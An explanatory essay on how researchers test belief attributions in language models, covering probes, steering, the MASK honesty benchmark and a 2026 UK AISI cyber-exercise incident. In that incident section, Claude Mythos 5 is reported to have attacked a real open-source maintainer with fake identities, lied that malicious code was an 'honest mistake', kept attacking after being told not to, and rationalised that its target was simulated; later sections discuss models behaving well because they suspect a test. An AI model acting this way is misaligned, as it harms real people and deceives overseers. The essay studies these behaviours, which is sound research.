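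Experiments support this worry. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training the reconstructions kept improving but the descriptions became less informative, for example about when a passage was written. The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level during training, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased in other models. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training, but this only works for claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes claims about what a model believes.

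Researchers can also check a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyme about the carrot, in which Claude plans to end the line with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked in about half of the attempts, and the line often ended with "mouse" or "house". But since the new description contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

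A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, steered the model accordingly, and got many more odd numbers than when they steered it in a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. One could test this by asking the steered model to explain the scoring rule to someone else or to bet on which numbers would score. A tendency to write odd numbers would not explain answers that treated even numbers as penalised.

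Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of a model's activations seemed to contain more than the model could report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The activations may therefore contain information about the writers that the model doesn't use when asked. But the copy of the model that writes the descriptions is also a language model, and may have worked out some of the answers. Even if the information was in the activations, a representationalist would count it as a belief only if the model used it in the right way.

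A log of attitudes would also have to record whose they are. A model told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red can answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that models represent the two colours in the same kind of "slot" and use a separate mechanism to select the right one. When Steele and colleagues swapped the contents of the slots between belief and reality in three models, the answers moved 87% to 95% of the way to what the new contents implied. So a researcher who finds "blue" in the activations can't yet tell whether the model believes that the cup is blue or only that Anna believes it is.

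### Belief or acceptance?

People sometimes rely on a proposition they don't believe. Suppose Ann is organising an outdoor wedding. She thinks it will probably stay dry, but she hires a marquee and plans everything as if it will rain. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so Ann doesn't take an umbrella when she goes to the shops that day. Her belief that it will probably stay dry is the same in both situations, because it depends on her evidence.

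Friedman and Duede argue that truth probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. An accepted proposition also guides behaviour, can be about any subject, and has to fit reasonably well with others, so it could satisfy much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. Friedman and Duede propose testing models in many settings that vary both the evidence and the practical stakes. They would still use probes and similar tools, but to support these tests.

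The experiments with implanted claims give them some support. An ordinary truth probe classed a claim as true whether the model had learned it from documents or only read it in a prompt, and the two cases differed only when the model was challenged. Still, a prompted model that abandons a claim may have believed it until someone gave it a reason not to. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, so an experimenter who wants to rule out belief has to challenge the model without giving it evidence, for example by changing only the consequences of being wrong.

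It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it. Suppose a model acts on a claim when little is at stake but not when a mistake would be serious. It may have merely accepted the claim in the first case. Or it may have a credence of 0.9 in both cases, but need only 0.8 to act in the first and 0.95 in the second. Smolin and Wilder allowed for such thresholds when they inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers. A probe could help, because if the second explanation is right, the probe's reading should stay the same when the stakes rise but change when the evidence changes.

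As a further check, researchers could use steering to shift the state that the probe detects. If only the model's stated probability changed, the state would look more like a habit of speech. If the model's bets and decisions also changed as expected from a new credence, probing and steering together could show that the model has one internal state that responds to evidence and guides many kinds of behaviour, which is most of what representationalists ask for. The tests would have to include sentences like the one about Los Angeles and Reno, because otherwise a model that relied on what most people accept could produce the same results.

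## How are belief hypotheses tested when the question is whether a model lied or thought a situation was unreal?

Suppose Ann tells Bob that it will stay dry, and then it rains. She was mistaken if she expected a dry day, but lied if she expected rain. Her words and the weather are the same in both cases, so Bob can't tell which without evidence about what she believed when she spoke.

### Assertion against belief

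On the usual definition, lying is asserting something one believes to be false. Many philosophers add that the liar must intend to deceive. The statement itself can be true. If Ann expects rain but tells Bob it will stay dry, she has lied even if it does stay dry. Someone who has no view about the weather and makes up a forecast is not lying in this sense. So saying that a model lied attributes a belief to it, and anyone who thinks models have no beliefs must also think that they never lie.

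The definition of lying also requires an assertion. An actor who announces on stage that it is midnight isn't lying, because the audience doesn't take him to be telling them the time. Users often ask language models to play parts, so an accusation of lying can be wrong either because the model believed what it wrote or because it wasn't asserting it.

### The MASK benchmark

A test that counts false answers can't distinguish lies from mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. Its own test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead anyone.

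To test whether a model lies about where Los Angeles is, the tester first asks in neutral conversations whether it is east or west of Reno, wording the question in different ways, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. In another conversation, the tester tells the model that it works for a travel company whose brochure wrongly places Los Angeles west of Reno, and a customer asks which direction is correct. If the model said "east" before and says "west" now, it has lied, but avoiding the question doesn't count as lying. If it says "west" every time, it is inaccurate but honest. If its neutral answers disagreed with one another, the tester treats it as having no belief to contradict.

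The benchmark has over 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure they put on a model. Some examples give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact, as the travel company example does. Others give it private information and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told. The rest prompt it to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

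Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of the time did well on older tests of truthfulness, yet often lied under pressure. Interventions on their internal representations made them more honest. The first result is a good reason to measure accuracy and honesty separately, since a single score would have hidden the difference.

### If the neutral answer isn't the belief

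All these verdicts depend on the neutral answer being what the model believes. Suppose that a model lies about a fraction L of yes-or-no claims, that its neutral answers misstate its beliefs about a fraction e of them, and that the two are unrelated. The test will then find a contradiction in a fraction

m = L(1 − e) + (1 − L)e

of cases. If e is 0.1, a model that never lies will appear to lie 10% of the time. A model that appears to lie 40% of the time really does so 37.5% of the time. Occasional errors in finding out what a model believes therefore matter a lot for nearly honest models and very little for models that lie often.

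Asking several neutral questions reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If developers have trained a model to give a standard answer on a sensitive subject, it will give that answer however the tester words the question. If pressure then leads it to say what it really believes, the test will record that honest statement as a lie.

The pressure may also change the belief. The neutral and pressured questions go to different instances of the model, and the pressured one comes with more text, which may include something that looks like evidence. This is unlikely to matter for a question about the capital of France, but it matters more for the examples with private information. The benchmark has no neutral questions for those examples because the model already has the facts in its prompt, so the tester has to assume that the model believes its prompt. However, Slocum and colleagues found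 that models often abandon a prompted claim when someone challenges it.

Some of the examples may not involve assertions either. A novelist who continues a draft full of falsehoods isn't lying, and the same could be true of a model asked to continue one. High scores for lying are therefore more convincing when the user sincerely wants to know something and the model has reason to think so.

### An attack on a real software project

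In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately switched off some safety filters and allowed access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

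At least one thing the model wrote looks like a lie. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected to the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to have fixed it, while trying to add malicious code again. The second attempt is good evidence that the model knew what the code was for, so no neutral question is needed here. But if the model took the reviewer for a character in the exercise, it could have been playing a part, so even this accusation depends partly on what it believed about the reviewer.

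Mythos 5's reasoning about whether the situation was real was mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real. But it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, and it called them "personas". In August, UK AISI said it could not yet be certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

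This suggests a hypothesis about the model's belief:

H: Mythos 5 attacked the project because it believed that the maintainer was not a real person outside the exercise.

If H is true, the model would not have attacked without that belief. This would make the incident less alarming, although a model that so easily takes real people to be unreal is also dangerous. Such a mistake would have been easier to understand in four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

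### Telling the model that its target is real

If H is true, convincing the model that the maintainer is a real outsider should make it stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, so it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the plan would affect real people, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that only a coincidence of keywords connected the developers with the exercise.

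The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system generated plausible results for its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran this 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

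After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to say that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in every run, where "continuing" includes preparing a further attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

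The failed prediction doesn't refute H by itself, because the prediction also relied on an auxiliary assumption:

A: The clarifications convinced the model that the maintainer was real.

One can keep H by giving up A. The model may have read that its target was a real person and not believed it, as Ann may hear a forecast of rain and think the forecaster is joking. But the model would have to have disbelieved the clarifications in nearly every run. Suppose they convinced it in a fraction f of independent runs, and that it always stopped when convinced. The probability that it would continue in all 25 runs is then (1 − f)²⁵, which is about 7% if f is 0.1 and 0.4% if f is 0.2.

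### Did it believe what it was told?

The obvious evidence for A is the model's answer that a real person would be harmed, but the instance that gave this answer was not the one that attacked. Being asked about harm makes a model consider it, and the attacking instance may never have done so while working on its task. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. Like Schwitzgebel's driver on his way to the closed bridge, the model may have had the information and failed to use it. This would not support H, because the model would have attacked without considering whether the maintainer was real, rather than because it believed he wasn't.

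There is also evidence against A, so somebody who gives up A to save H is not just inventing an excuse. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn, and Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. In another experiment, they told models to investigate before answering. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while other models often concluded that he was real.

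However, the model gave poor reasons for its conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. It often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because there were signs that he used an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use one. Sometimes it argued that a proper exercise would never let it attack an outsider, so the person it was attacking couldn't be an outsider. That argument assumes the exercise was meant to include the attack. In a few answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it had been released that June.

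All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that would have let the model continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the trend in the model's answers. The researchers had another model assess what Mythos 5 had observed during the 25 runs. In 18 runs it judged that the observations counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one run that they counted in favour of it.

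If they are right, H at least partly reverses cause and effect, and the model came to say that the maintainer was simulated because it was attacking him, much as people paid $1 to call a boring task fun later rated it as more enjoyable. The belief might still have mattered if the model would have stopped had it failed to convince itself that he was simulated.

The test for motivated reasoning could be stronger. The maintainer was real, so all the arguments that he was simulated had a false conclusion, which makes their faults easier to find. Researchers could build an exercise that the model can finish only if a certain person is real, for example because it needs an outsider's permission. If its bad arguments then favoured the conclusion that the person was real, it would be hard to attribute them to a general tendency to think situations are simulated.

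### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The simplest further experiment would be to provide the clarifications earlier. Even the fully edited summary described an attack already under way and listed ways to continue it among the next steps, so the model may have been following its own plan. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from a certain point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If clarifications before that point greatly reduced the 83%, H would look more plausible than it does now.

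The section telling the model not to attack also needs to be split up, because it both forbade the attack and repeated that the developers were real. It stopped most of the attacks, so the model was able to act on what the summary contained. If the prohibition alone stops as many attacks as the full section, the model was obeying an instruction. If the statement that the developers are real stops attacks without the prohibition, the model's belief about them made a difference.

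Researchers who can see the activations could also train a probe on other scenarios to distinguish people a model takes to be real from people it takes to be staged, then read the probe when Mythos 5 acts. If the reading moved to "real" as the clarifications were added and the attack continued, that would support A and be strong evidence against H. If it stayed at "staged", H would remain possible, and if H is true, steering the state towards "real" should stop the attack. A model can represent the claim in its summary without accepting it, just as it can represent Anna's false belief about a cup, so the probe would have to distinguish representing a claim from accepting it.

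Finally, someone could give the model a choice between two equally promising routes to its goal, one through the maintainer and one through a target clearly labelled as part of the exercise. If the model believes both are staged, it has no reason to prefer either. If it suspects the maintainer is real and cares at all about avoiding harm to him, it should choose the labelled target.

H also implies that the model would be unwilling to attack a real outsider to finish its task. Some evidence against this comes from a larger evaluation, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5, which tried in only 1% of runs, mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

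These results make H unlikely as a full explanation. Mythos 5 probably did sometimes treat the maintainer as simulated, but its answers about him did not reliably predict whether it would attack, and it showed little sign of looking for a reason to stop. This conclusion relies heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to verify.

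### When a model thinks it is being tested

A model may believe that its surroundings are simulated or that somebody is testing whether it behaves well. The first belief could make it behave worse than it would in the real world, because nothing seems to be at stake, while the second could make it behave better.

The second possibility makes the improvement in newer models hard to interpret. In the 100 exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. But the newer models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so UK AISI cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

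Counting such remarks is a crude way to measure the belief. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected a test all along without writing this down, or it may have thought of the idea only when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. That figure seems to come from something other than the model's open remarks, so it may include suspicions the model did not state.

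Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacking because it suspected a test or because it was better trained. To find out which, researchers would have to change the belief, by removing whatever gives the test away or by steering the model's activations, and see whether it attacks. If it still didn't attack, better training would be the more likely explanation. Comparing the runs in which it suspected a test with those in which it didn't can't answer the question, because it attacked in neither.

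The belief that a situation is simulated raises similar problems. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. But models also make such claims when the work is real, as OpenAI found in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, because dismissing every such case requires assuming both that the model believed what it wrote and that it would have behaved well if it had thought the situation was real.

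### Chimpanzees, controls and labels

In the 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for it or named the water and then the bird, and a single episode can't show which. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, also at UK AISI, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own was repeating the mistakes of that period. They thought researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions and a clear theory to test, and too readily described models in terms that suit human minds.

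The incident in July was an anecdote in this sense, and UK AISI warned at the time that it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. One well-documented case can show that a model is able to do something, but not why it did it. The later study answers much of the criticism, because it started from a hypothesis about the model's belief, varied the information relevant to it, repeated each condition 25 times and compared several models. It still lacked some useful controls, such as an exercise in which the maintainer really was staged. A model that responded to the facts would attack more often when the maintainer was staged than when he was real, whereas one that attacked only to finish its task would do so equally often in both cases.

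Testing a deception detector requires some examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these, because to label an example they must already know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. For instance, someone who labels the "honest mistake" deceptive has assumed that the model was really addressing the reviewer and not performing for an imaginary one.

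One reply is to use examples in which the researchers control the belief, for instance by training a false claim into a model or instructing it to lie. Smith and colleagues consider such workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. A model that lies on instruction may be in a different state from one that misleads people for its own purposes, so a detector that works on the first could fail on the second.

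Another reply is that labels can be useful without being certain. When doctors can't diagnose a disease with certainty, they evaluate new tests for it by combining several imperfect signs. Researchers could do the same with a model's neutral answers, its choices when lying brings it no advantage, and its activations. This works only if the signs aren't all wrong in the same cases. A model that had convinced itself that a real person was simulated might give the same wrong answer on every measure, but it would then be mistaken about the person rather than lying.
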